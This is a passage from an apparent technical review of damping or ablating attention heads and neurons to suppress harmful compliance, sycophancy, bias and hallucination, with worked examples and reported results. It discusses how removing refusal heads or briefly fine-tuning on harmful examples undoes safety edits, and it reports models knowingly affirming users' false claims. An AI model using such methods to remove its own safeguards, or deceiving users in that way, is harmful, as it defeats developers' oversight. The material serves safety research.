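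The last two rows show how much the dose depends on the replacement value b. Damping toward the midpoint gives a dose of exactly g on both prompts. In practice, a developer would use an average over many prompts, which may lie far from the midpoint of a particular pair. When Ahmad and colleagues placed mean ablation on this scale, some doses reached 5.1 because the two activations in a pair were close together, which made Δ small.

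The law assumes that both prompts in a pair receive the same dose, and scaling toward zero gives them different doses. Under the linear model in the paper's appendix, a later unit's contribution then depends on the average of the two. The terms in 2m/Δ cancel, since they have opposite signs, and the average dose is g. In the table, the doses for halving are −1 and 2, which average 0.5. The predicted contribution is therefore

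E = own + γg

For the Qwen neuron, halving the core would raise the contribution from −2.94 to −2.36, a compensation of 0.58, and zeroing the core would raise it to −1.78, a compensation of 1.16. These predictions come from the dose law, not from measurement, and several of the doses in the table lie outside the range where the law holds. If they are right, the rest of the model cancels the same share of a small change as of a large one, so softening an intervention reduces both the disturbance and the compensation but does not by itself avoid compensation.

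Proportional compensation can't explain why *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* found an effect from removing heads but no consistent effect from halving them. The leveling-off that Ahmad and colleagues observed at large doses may explain the difference. Counterweights may offset a smaller share of the effect when removal pushes the dose far outside the normal range than they do under moderate damping. Removal would also give later layers activations they rarely receive. An experiment could look for this pattern by measuring the total effect at several values of g and checking where it stops being proportional to 1 − g, though redundant heads could produce a similar curve.

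### Testing an edit for compensation

A developer can detect self-repair by comparing an edit's direct and total effects at the strength that will be used. Suppose a model's compliance score (the logit of a compliant first word minus that of a refusing one) is 3.0. Damping a few heads has a direct effect of −1.2, but the score falls only to 2.6, so the total effect is −0.4 and the rest of the model has restored 0.8.

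The next task is to find the components responsible. Scores from the intact model are a poor guide, since a backup may have little effect there. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures each remaining head twice:

score = (effect of ablating the head after the first set is gone) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

Subtracting a head's effect in the intact model matters because some heads are important both before and after the first set is ablated. Suppose ablating head A has an effect of 0.02 in the intact model and 0.30 after the first set is gone, while for head B the effects are 0.40 and 0.41. Head B has the larger effect both times, but head A's effect grows much more, so head A scores 0.28 and head B scores 0.01. Gong and colleagues define the effect as the overall change in the model's predictions, so calculating it doesn't require the correct answer.

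Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name movers in GPT-2 Small, where the eight documented backups were among 141 candidate heads. The method ranked the backups above the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact model and 0.76 for the effect after removal without the subtraction. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, with similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

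A high rank still doesn't prove that a head is responsible for the repair. To check this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight candidates at their outputs from the intact model so that they couldn't compensate. The score for the right name fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups and 0.27 when they held random heads, though the random result varied widely. In the compliance example, if holding the candidates lowers the score from 2.6 to 2.0, they account for 0.6 of the 0.8 that came back. The remaining 0.2 could come from normalization, neurons or heads the search missed.

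Ablating the first set and the candidates together is a stronger test, because it also removes whatever the candidates were doing before. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, as it was in GPT-2 Small, the two groups can substitute for each other. The method's choices were less convincing by this test. Removing the name movers with the method's top eight heads gave a score 0.99 away from the score for removing them with the documented backups, only a little better than the 1.24 for random heads. The effect on the full set of next-token probabilities was much closer to the documented result.

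The evidence beyond this example is positive but modest. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to account for more of the measured repair, but the average rank correlation across the 12 was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method chose explained the response to an ablation better than random heads did, but they beat a stronger control in only five. None of these tests involved harmful behavior. A safety team could adapt the method by damping the first set instead of removing it, which would find the heads that respond to the intended edit.

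Removing the backups as well is not always the right remedy, because they may serve other purposes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that two unrelated tasks in GPT-2 Medium share about 78% of their most important heads. A developer can instead recompute the component scores after each small step, as selective pruning does, or strengthen the original edit until the behavior falls far enough. Attack success rates measured on full responses already reflect any self-repair on the tested prompts, so comparing damping and removal at equal attack success needs no separate correction.

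Some behaviors may have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the connections that four models use to distinguish living things from objects, removes them, and searches the remaining connections. The second search found almost nothing that could do the same job, though it could have missed a backup that is spread over many weak connections or appears only with other kinds of text. Rushing and Nanda also noticed informally that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, perhaps because a model needs these heads on nearly every prompt.

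## Measuring what else the model loses

Self-repair weakens an edit's intended effect, while collateral loss is the damage the edit does elsewhere. Collateral loss has several causes, and a gentler intervention reduces some more than others.

### Where the losses come from

One component often serves several functions. Suppose an attention head's output contains 4 units of a signal that promotes harmful answers and 6 units of a signal that tracks grammar. Zeroing the output removes both signals, while halving it leaves 2 units of the harmful signal and 3 of the grammar signal. Halving helps here only if the model can still write grammatically with 3 units but can't produce the harmful answer with 2.

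An edit can also remove some directions from a head's output instead of scaling down the whole output. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) compared this approach with zeroing whole heads, using gender bias in four small, older models. One method zeroed the 20 heads most sensitive to a change of pronoun. The other, called ROBIN, removed only the four directions in which each head's output differed most between "he" and "she", and left the other 60 alone. Each cell in the table gives the bias gap, then the perplexity on ordinary text.

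| Model | Original | 20 heads zeroed | Four directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 / 12.1 | 20.73 / 13.4 | 19.14 / 12.0 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 / 13.6 | 2.15 / 25.2 | 2.51 / 14.5 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 / 71.4 | 10.50 / 96.3 | 9.78 / 75.6 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 / 126.2 | 4.49 / 311.9 | 6.95 / 135.3 |

Jahan ranked the heads slightly differently in the two arms, but at least 15 of the 20 chosen heads were the same, so most of the difference in results probably comes from how the heads were changed. ROBIN did better on both measures in BERT and GPT-2. In the distilled models, zeroing narrowed the gap more but roughly doubled perplexity or raised it further. The gap is the difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, so it also shrinks when both probabilities fall in proportion. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 give a gap of 20 percentage points, while 0.06 and 0.04 give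 a gap of 2, though the ratio between the pronouns is the same. Jahan also used the same collection of sentences to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the gap.

Activations outside their normal range are another cause. A factor between 0 and 1 keeps an activation between zero and its original value, which is usually safer than a large negative clamp. But halving an activation can still change what later layers compute, and thousands of small changes can add up, as they did when constant damping ruined MPT-7B. Amplification can push an activation far beyond its original value. In the *H-Neurons* scaling test of six models, compliance with false premises, misleading context, user doubts and harmful requests generally rose with the factor. In Gemma-3-4B, however, compliance with user doubts rose at first, then fell as the factor kept increasing. The paper suggests that strong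 amplification can push internal states out of their normal range, so a drop in bad behavior at an extreme setting may be a symptom of damage.

An edit also changes the length of the residual stream. The normalization behind some self-repair happens before every layer, not just before the logits, so the edit rescales unrelated contributions too. Suppose everything else in the stream has length 8, and the component writes a vector of length 6 at right angles to it. The full stream then has length 10. Removing the component shortens it to 8, so everything else is 25% larger after normalization than it was before the edit.

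| g | Length of the write | Length of the stream | Share of everything else after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8.54 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 14.42 | 0.55 |

Halving a component shifts the scale about two thirds as much as removing it, because the stream's length depends on squared magnitudes. The figure is three quarters for a much smaller write at right angles to the rest of the stream, and it falls to half only if the write points the same way as the rest. Softening therefore reduces the shift less than the factor suggests, and doubling a component can shift the scale more than deleting it.

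An edit can cause over-refusal without damaging any of the model's capabilities. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score reaches 5, a disguised harmful request scores 4, and a harmless question about locks scores 3.5. Adding 2 to the score makes the model refuse both, while adding 1.2 makes it refuse only the harmful one. If the harmful request scored 3.2 instead, any increase large enough to block it would also block the harmless question. A softer edit therefore avoids over-refusal only when the model already scores the harmful request above the harmless one. ASGuard's trained scaling, for instance, caused more over-refusal than removal did in three of its four models.

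### Comparing at equal suppression

Comparing the two styles at equal suppression, instead of at their default settings, takes five steps:

1. Rank the components once and use the same ranking for both arms.
2. In the hard arm, vary the number of components removed. In the soft arm, vary both the number and g.
3. At every setting, measure the unwanted behavior and each kind of loss on a set of tuning prompts.
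4. Choose a target level for the unwanted behavior, and pick the setting in each arm that reaches it with the smallest loss.
5. Measure the chosen settings again on new prompts.

The soft arm shouldn't include g = 0. Otherwise it would include every setting in the hard arm and could never do worse in step 4. The soft arm also has more settings to try, and so more chances of a lucky result, which is why step 5 matters. A ranking based on ablation may favor removal, so we suggest repeating the comparison with a ranking made at partial strength.

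The numbers below are invented. The original model answers 60% of harmful requests.

| Arm | Heads changed | g | Harmful requests answered | Benchmark points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, default | 20 | 0 | 6% | 6.0 |
| Hard | 8 | 0 | 15% | 2.0 |
| Soft, default | 20 | 0.5 | 30% | 2.5 |
| Soft | 20 | 0.2 | 15% | 4.5 |
| Soft | 40 | 0.5 | 15% | 3.5 |

At the default settings, the model loses 2.5 points with soft reweighting and 6.0 with hard ablation, but soft reweighting leaves five times as many harmful answers. At the 15% target, the ranking reverses: the model loses 2.0 points when eight heads are removed and 3.5 with the best soft setting. The ranking could reverse again for another target or another kind of loss, so researchers should publish the whole curve.

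Changing the same number of heads in two interventions doesn't ensure that their effects match. Jain and colleagues found that ablating six high-priority sycophancy heads together had only 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum of their separate effects. Damage to the model also may not grow steadily with the number of heads. In Jahan's GPT-2 experiment, zeroing 20 heads raised perplexity by 35%, but zeroing some smaller number raised it up to eightfold. Testing only that smaller number would have made zeroing look much more harmful.

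### What to test

| Test | What it catches |
|---|---|
| General benchmarks in knowledge, mathematics and code | Lost facts and skills |
| Instructions with formats, length limits or several conditions | A model that knows the answer but no longer does what the user asked |
| Long replies, scored for coherence | Repetition, drift and broken sentences that build up over hundreds of tokens |
| Harmless requests close to the target | Over-refusal, and the loss of good behavior that resembles the bad |
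| Random components from the same layers, changed equally strongly | Effects that any similar disturbance would cause |

The near-target tests depend on the behavior. For sycophancy, they should include cases where the user is right to object. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* challenged Gemma-3-4B's answers to factual questions. The model abandoned a correct answer on 21% of the questions and corrected a wrong one on 11%. An edit that made the model keep its original answer whenever it was challenged would prevent the corrections as well as the errors.

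Benchmarks can also stay level while the target behavior gets worse. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) identified heads that signal that a statement is false, both when a model judges the statement alone and when a user asserts it. Zeroing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%. The heads had been helping the model resist sycophancy. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 50% before and after zeroing. If half of the statements were true, that is no better than guessing, so the unchanged score is weak evidence that the model lost nothing.

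Perplexity misses over-refusal because ordinary text contains few requests to refuse and because the test always supplies the correct previous tokens. Even in a test made up entirely of harmless requests with helpful 200-token replies, an edit could lower the probability of the helpful first token from 0.90 to 0.05 without changing the other 199 predictions, because the test supplies the helpful opening. The average loss would rise by ln(0.90/0.05)/200, or about 0.014, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 10.15. In actual use, the model would start a helpful reply only 5% of the time.

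Safety scores have the opposite weakness, because broken text can look safe or fair. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) repeated a published method that zeroes heads linked to social bias. Alam asked Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B which of two social groups better fitted a description, such as "more trustworthy". Choosing a group counted as unfair, and declining counted as fair. The method's formula was ambiguous, so Alam zeroed two sets of ten heads in each model and tested each set on 80 new questions. The unfairness rate rose by 1.3 to 11.1 points in three of the four cases.

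In the fourth case, the rate of unfair answers fell by 12.7 points to 58.2%, but 25 of the 80 answers were unclassifiable. The figures imply that 32 of the other 55 were unfair and 23 were fair. If Alam had counted the unclassifiable answers as fair, the rate would have been 32/80, or 40%, and the edit would have looked very successful. Leaving them out can still distort the rate, because the questions that produced them may not be typical. Alam therefore excluded any test in which more than 20% of answers were unclassifiable.

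*Attention Pruning* (2025) used small neural networks to predict how each combination of active and inactive attention heads would affect fairness and usefulness, and reports up to 40% less gender bias. Alam points out that in one row of the paper's tables, a random pruning had the best bias score but a perplexity about a million times that of the original model.

A single random control is not enough, because one draw could make the selected heads look either helpful or harmful. Alam drew ten random sets per model from the same layers as the selected heads. Among the sets that left the text readable, the unfairness rate ranged from 64.1% to 100% in Qwen, which started at 76.2%, and from 60.3% to 88.6% in Llama, which started at 70.8%. Alam recommends using at least ten matched sets. Alam also tested heads that scored highly for fair answers rather than unfair ones. Zeroing those heads reliably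 reduced refusals to choose a group, which shows that the experiment could detect a real effect.

### Steer2Edit

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, February 2026) reports trade-off curves instead of single settings. The method starts with a steering vector v, the average difference in a layer's output between two kinds of response, in this case refusals and ordinary helpful answers. It then spreads the effect of v over many heads and neurons by editing their weights, instead of adding v on every input.

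For a component with output matrix W and average input μ, the method first measures how well the average output lines up with the vector:

c = cos(v, Wμ)

It then sets the size of the edit, λ, and changes the weights:

λ = sign(c) · max(|c| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

ΔW = λ·v̂·k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. The setting ρ controls the overall strength, and α controls how many components stay unchanged.

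Substituting k̂ shows what the edit does. For any input, it multiplies the part of the output along v̂ by

1 + λ/|Wᵀv̂|

and leaves everything at right angles to v̂ alone. Steer2Edit is therefore soft reweighting of one direction, with a separate factor for each component. Here are four invented heads, with ρ = 0.2, α = 0.8 and |Wᵀv̂| = 1.

| c | λ | Factor along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
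| 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.18 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The method strengthens heads that support refusal, weakens those that oppose it, and ignores those with weak scores.

Sun and colleagues plotted refusal under two kinds of attack against average accuracy on mathematics, code and commonsense questions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the edited models refused more often than models steered with any of three methods at the same accuracy. On Mistral-7B, one steering method came close. The next table adds two methods that also select individual components. ITI adds a vector to the outputs of chosen heads, and AUSteer multiplies chosen activations, by six in these runs.

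| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusal under attack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| ITI, compromise setting | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| ITI, safest setting | 81.8% | 9.0% |
| AUSteer, compromise setting | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, safest setting | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

At nearly equal refusal, AUSteer leaves accuracy 12 points lower than Steer2Edit does, although it seems to do slightly less damage at its compromise setting. Each method chose its own components, so the comparison doesn't show whether the choice of components or the form of the edit caused the difference. Steer2Edit also had three settings to tune, starting with a grid of 125 combinations, while the sweeps covered 16 combinations for ITI and 32 for AUSteer.

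Before editing, the model already refused 60.1% of borderline harmless prompts, and Steer2Edit raised this to 66.4%. Ordinary steering with a similar level of over-refusal (65.8%) refused only 60.5% of attacks. A stronger version refused 80.1% of attacks but also 76.0% of the harmless prompts. This is good evidence that the edit was more selective than a uniform push toward refusal.

Sun and colleagues also replaced the graded strengths with a hard cutoff that selected the same number of components. On Llama-2, refusal fell to 41.3% and accuracy to 18.6%, so graded strengths did better on both measures. On Mistral, the cutoff produced less refusal than graded strengths (59.9% against 73.2%) but higher accuracy (45.6% against 40.2%), and these results alone don't show which is better. Editing every component destroyed both safety and accuracy in these models. But when the goal was to make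 Gemma-2-2B more truthful, editing every component did slightly better than the full method on both measures.

The edit reduced accuracy much more in some models than in others. In Llama-2-70B, refusal rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but average accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. Accuracy fell 21 points in mathematics and only 7 in code, so the average understates the loss in mathematics. In the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusal rose from 73.9% to 98.2%, while accuracy on text questions fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%. None of these experiments included zeroing the same components, so they support graded edits over uniform steering but not over hard ablation.

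### Sycophancy and hallucination at several strengths

Few studies of these behaviors vary the strength of an edit and measure side effects at each setting. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues varied the strength by zeroing, one after another, the early heads that carry a user's opinion. They started with the heads whose removal most improved accuracy under pressure while preserving accuracy on plain questions. A few heads were enough in Llama-3.1-8B, but the signal was spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, so zeroing a fixed number of heads would be a different strength of edit in each model. Their measure of side effects was accuracy on the same kind of multiple-choice question, which can't reveal damage to long replies or to justified changes of mind.

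*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* varied the number of heads it steered and the steering strength, though it added a direction to the heads' outputs instead of scaling them. Stronger steering away from sycophancy generally improved Gemma-3-4B's answers after a challenge, and accuracy before the challenge stayed fairly stable. But stronger steering also moved the model's next-token probabilities further from those of the original model, which accuracy on short answers did not show.

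| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned, original | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Correct answers abandoned, heads steered | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Accuracy after a challenge, original | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Accuracy after a challenge, random direction | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Accuracy after a challenge, prompt to stay truthful | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Accuracy after a challenge, heads steered | 53.6% | 49.3% |

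The random control supports the choice of direction. But in Llama, a simple instruction achieved nearly the same accuracy as the edit and also raised accuracy before the challenge by almost 7 points. An internal edit should therefore have to outperform both a prompt and a random edit.

Neuron blocks were more fragile. Steering one block in Llama raised accuracy after a challenge from 37.2% to 41.5%. Steering four blocks at the same strength lowered it to 36.0% and cut accuracy before the challenge from 51.8% to 41.5%. This kind of steering also often produced incoherent or repetitive text. Training a small set of neurons carries a similar risk. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) used this approach against sycophancy and warns that it is easy to train the neurons too much or too little, with catastrophic forgetting as a result.

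For hallucination, the side effects are harder to judge. *H-Neurons* found that damping its selected neurons generally reduced compliance in the four tests, and that smaller models were more sensitive. One test counts following false information in a supplied text as over-compliance, so a lower score could also mean that the model ignores documents it was asked to use. The method for selecting neurons already favored good trivia accuracy after suppression, so trivia accuracy is not an independent check for damage. The paper concludes that simple suppression or amplification is not enough to reduce hallucination while keeping a model helpful.

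*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* found no significant effect from zeroing hallucination neurons or from multiplying their outputs by 0.5, 1.5, 2 or 3. Even tripling the outputs changed the rate of wrong answers by less than half a percentage point. Classifiers based on the neurons also performed much worse outside the field used to train them, with an average AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.78 within it. Because no setting suppressed hallucination, soft reweighting and hard ablation can't be compared at equal suppression here, and a small loss in other abilities isn't a reason to use either.

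## Testing whether the change lasts

An edit that suppresses a behavior with little damage to other capabilities can still fail later if users phrase a request differently, a customer fine-tunes the model, or someone with access to the weights tries to undo the edit. The results of ordinary tests already reflect any self-repair, but testing for relearning requires training the model further.

### Four kinds of pressure

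| Pressure | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New wording and new domains | The edit covers more than the prompts behind its design | Whether training can bring the behavior back |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Ordinary customization won't undo the edit by accident | Whether deliberate training will |
| Fine-tuning on examples of the behavior | Recovery takes more data or training than the test used | Whether a longer run would succeed |
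| Running the weights without the inference-time mask | The edit is part of the weights | Whether someone can rescale or retrain them |

Gated clamps and other changes applied only at inference necessarily fail the last test, so they suit only models whose weights stay private.

Passing one test is little evidence that a model will pass the others. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studied two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Both often affirm a user's false claim when the system prompt tells them to please the user, although they know the right answer. Tang and Khanna trained the models to answer under this pressure as they would without it, rather than editing components, and then fine-tuned the trained models further. The table shows how often an automatic check found the false claim in answers to held-out questions.

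| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| After suppression | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| After 100 further steps on harmless questions | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| After 10 steps on deceptive answers from the suppression data | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| After 10 steps on deceptive answers to other questions | 78.8% | 80.6% |

The suppression survived harmless training almost intact, but ten steps of restoring training undid it. The automatic check somewhat overstates the rates in the last two rows. After auditing the flagged answers, Tang and Khanna put those rates at 52% for examples from the suppression data and 61% to 69% for examples from other questions.

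Suppression also worked well with new wording. With three rephrased instructions and a new way of applying the pressure, the rate was 3% to 10%, compared with 23% to 75% in the original models. Suppression was less effective on lies encouraged by a persona in the system prompt, which made up only 13% to 18% of the training data. The rate of these lies fell from 44% to 21% in one model and from 35% to 18% in the other.

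Tests that try to restore a suppressed behavior need a control, because training on ten examples might teach the behavior to any model. Tang and Khanna trained the original models on the same ten examples, and those models then gave in on 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously resisted. The suppressed models gave in at higher rates, so the training probably reactivated something that the suppression had not removed.

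### How training can undo an edit to a neuron

The effect of further training on a neuron depends on which of its weights the edit changed. Take a neuron without a bias that writes

y = w_out·σ(w_in·x)

where σ is its nonlinear function, such as ReLU or SiLU, and σ(0) = 0. Let G be the gradient of the training loss with respect to y. The chain rule gives

gradient for w_out = σ(w_in·x)·G

gradient for w_in = (w_out·G)·σ'(w_in·x)·x

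If an edit sets only w_out to zero, the neuron writes nothing but still computes its activation, so the gradient for w_out is nonzero on any input that activates the neuron. The gradient for w_in is zero at first because it has w_out as a factor. After one step w_out is no longer zero, and both sets of weights can then change.

If the edit sets both a neuron's input weights w_in and its output weights w_out to zero, its activation is σ(0) = 0, so the gradient for w_out is zero. The gradient for w_in is also zero because w_out = 0. Training therefore changes neither set of weights, and the neuron stays dead however long training lasts.

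If only w_in is zeroed, whether the neuron can recover depends on σ. The gradient for w_out is zero, but the gradient for w_in contains σ'(0). For SiLU, σ'(0) is 0.5, so the neuron can recover. For ReLU, software usually sets σ'(0) to 0, so the neuron stays dead.

A damped neuron keeps both gradients. In the next example, x = 1, w_in = 2, w_out = 1 and σ is ReLU, so the original output is 2. Training favors a larger output, with G = −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. (In practice G would differ between the rows.)

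| Edit | Gradient for w_out | Gradient for w_in | Output before the step | Output after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_out halved | −1 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| w_out zeroed | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient for w_out is the same whether the edit halved it or zeroed it, so the damped neuron recovers more easily mainly because its w_out starts at half its original value. Similarly, an attention head's output matrix still receives a gradient after it is zeroed, but if the matrix that produces the vectors the head averages is also zeroed, no part of the head receives one.

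Pruning software can make one-sided removal permanent. The method in *DADP* (2026) keeps a mask over deleted connections so they can't regrow, and then deletes any neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections. But the mask is part of the training code, so anyone who receives only the weights can train them without it.

Even a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all set to zero can return if the optimizer keeps information from earlier training. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients. *Criticality-Constrained Iterative Pruning for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Networks via Combined Importance Scoring* (2026) describes pruned weights that became nonzero at the first update for this reason. A new fine-tuning run starts with these averages at zero, so the problem mainly affects developers who prune a model during training.

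Methods such as B-TAP zero single weights, and these can regrow too. The gradient for a weight is the activation entering it times the gradient at its output, and neither factor includes the weight's own value. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Distance Is Not Enough* that if an input is active on the forgotten material but inactive on the fine-tuning data, harmless fine-tuning can't restore the weights it feeds into, because they get no gradient. The argument applies to halved weights as well as zeroed ones. It no longer holds if the fine-tuning data includes the forgotten material, because that material activates the inputs again.

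### Relearning in other neurons

A permanently dead neuron doesn't prevent relearning, because the training loss falls whichever neurons produce the behavior. Suppose the dead neuron in the example used to contribute 2 toward a harmful answer. Two other neurons, B and C, have activations of 2 and 1 on the same prompts but don't contribute to that answer yet. With G = −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 to B's output weight and 0.05 to C's. Their combined contribution grows by 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 per step, so they replace the missing 2 in eight steps.

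The neurons that most easily take over from removed ones are those already active on the right inputs. An early experiment by Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), reported in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, found signs of this. They took small models that could label names of people, places and organizations in text, ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, zeroed the top half, and retrained the models on the original task.

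In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the labeling score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning. Retraining for two passes over the training data raised it to 0.915. Before pruning, neurons that responded strongly to place names were most common in the last layer. After retraining, they were most common two layers earlier, and they tended to be neurons that had previously responded to related words. One neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", among other words, came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

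Lo and colleagues warn that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is loose. Removing half the neurons is also far cruder than a safety edit, and retraining on the full task restores an ability very directly. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage (a fall from 0.443 to 0.219) than removing the selected ones (0.434 to 0.385), so the selected neurons were not the most important ones in this model. The experiment still showed that a model can recover from pruning without restoring the pruned neurons.

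### Newer tests of pruned models

Recent tests use larger models and compare pruning with other ways of making a model forget. As described earlier, Orgad and colleagues restored much of what B-TAP had suppressed by fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples. Chen and colleagues measured recovery over time, using Llama-3.2 models that had learned a set of invented personal profiles. Their method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), scores each weight w by

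F = |w|·x_f/x_r

R = |w|·x_r/x_f

score = rank(F) − β·rank(R) + λ·rank(|w|)

where x_f and x_r are the sizes of the weight's input on the profiles to forget and on the material to keep. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) The ranks compare weights within one row of a matrix. β sets the penalty for weights that matter to the retained material, and λ favors large weights, so that zeroing them has a noticeable effect. In the main setting, FRP zeroes 3% of the weights in the neuron blocks.

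The team then fine-tuned each model on the forgotten and retained profiles together. The scores below measure how much of a forgotten text the model can complete word for word, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). NPO is a training method that makes the unwanted text less likely, and RMU, described in earlier sections, scrambles the model's internal state. An epoch is one pass over the data.

| 1-billion-parameter model | Usefulness before fine-tuning | Before | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 10 epochs |
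|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forgotten profiles | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.365 |
| RMU | 0.581 | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.792 | 0.999 |
| NPO | 0.568 | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.255 | 0.820 |
| FRP | 0.405 | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.203 | 0.752 |

RMU caused the most forgetting at first, but almost none of it lasted. FRP slowed the recovery of the forgotten knowledge but didn't prevent it. After ten epochs, the FRP model's score was about twice that of a model learning the profiles for the first time.

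FRP also left the model much less useful than the two training methods, which may explain some of its resistance. To check, Chen and colleagues varied the strength of FRP and RMU and compared versions that were about equally useful. RMU still recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times as much as FRP. They did not publish a similar comparison with NPO, which recovered only slightly more than FRP in the table and preserved far more usefulness.

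Recovery depended heavily on which weights were removed. Chen and colleagues also tested selective pruning, which Pochinkov and Schoots had not tested for relearning. When selective pruning and FRP each removed 5% of the weights in the neuron blocks, the recovery score rose by 0.144 after one epoch with selective pruning and by 0.043 with FRP. FRP again reduced usefulness more, to 0.315 compared with 0.499 for selective pruning.

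The results of fine-tuning only on harmless, retained material fit the gradient argument. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct initially answered 58.3% of questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge correctly. RMU lowered its accuracy to 47.9%, but fine-tuning raised it again to 55.2%. After FRP, accuracy was 42.9% before fine-tuning and 41.7% after it. However, FRP also cut the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

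A model can seem resistant to relearning because the edit never suppressed the behavior, leaving nothing to recover, or because the edit damaged the model so badly that fine-tuning may not recover much. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore measures change in the surrounding subject as well as in the forgotten material, which helps distinguish resistance from collapse. Its tests on Llama-3.1-8B also confirm that RMU is fragile, since accuracy on hazardous questions rose by 27 percentage points after modest retraining. A rise in accuracy is also hard to interpret when methods start from different levels, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) supplements its main results with a comparison at nearly equal suppression. In that comparison, adding the paper's own technique, MCU, still lowered both the accuracy after relearning and the size of the rise.

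None of these studies compares soft and hard versions of the same edit. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, using image classifiers. It tested one method that halves every weight and another that zeroes a random 20% of them, each followed by fine-tuning on the retained images. Neither method targets the weights behind the forgotten images, and the two change different sets of weights. The paper also tested SSD, the graded damping method, but not a version that zeroes the weights SSD dampens.

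The gradients suggest that training to restore the behavior would bring back damped components sooner than zeroed ones, because damped components start closer to their original strength. In both cases, though, other components may relearn the behavior first. Both edits should last through harmless training that never activates the edited weights. To test these predictions, researchers could adjust the two edits to suppress the behavior equally, then train both models on the same data and measure the behavior every few steps.

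### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

If a model's refusals depend on a few attention heads, anything that bypasses or damages those heads makes the model unsafe. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, August 2025) found this weakness in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored each head by how strongly its output points along the refusal direction. Removing the highest-scoring heads made the models answer harmful requests. Successful jailbreaks also lowered these heads' combined score.

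Their remedy, attention head dropout, switches off random heads during fine-tuning. On harmful prompts, each head has a 50% chance of contributing nothing, and the surviving heads count double to keep the expected total the same. In terms of the scaling factor, g is 0 or 2 at random. Harmless prompts use every head normally. Training minimizes

0.2 × (average of −log P(target response | harmful prompt), with dropout)
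+ 0.8 × (average of −log P(target response | harmless prompt), without dropout)

The target responses are the model's own earlier answers, including its answers to 256 harmful instructions.

A small example shows why this spreads refusal across heads. Suppose a model refuses when its heads write a total of at least 4 toward refusal. If one head writes 8, dropout removes the refusal half the time. If eight heads write 1 each, the surviving heads write 2 each, so the model refuses whenever at least two survive. It fails to refuse only when one or none survives, which has a probability of 9/256, or 3.5%. Training penalizes these failures, so it favors the second arrangement.

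Each cell in the table gives the value for the original model, then the value after training with dropout. The attack columns give the range over four automated methods of bypassing refusals.

| Model | Harmful answers under attack (%) | Over-refusal (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38–100 / 0–0.7 | 79.1 / 81.1 | 46.4 / 45.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74–100 / 0–1.3 | 62.6 / 60.2 | 65.0 / 63.8 |
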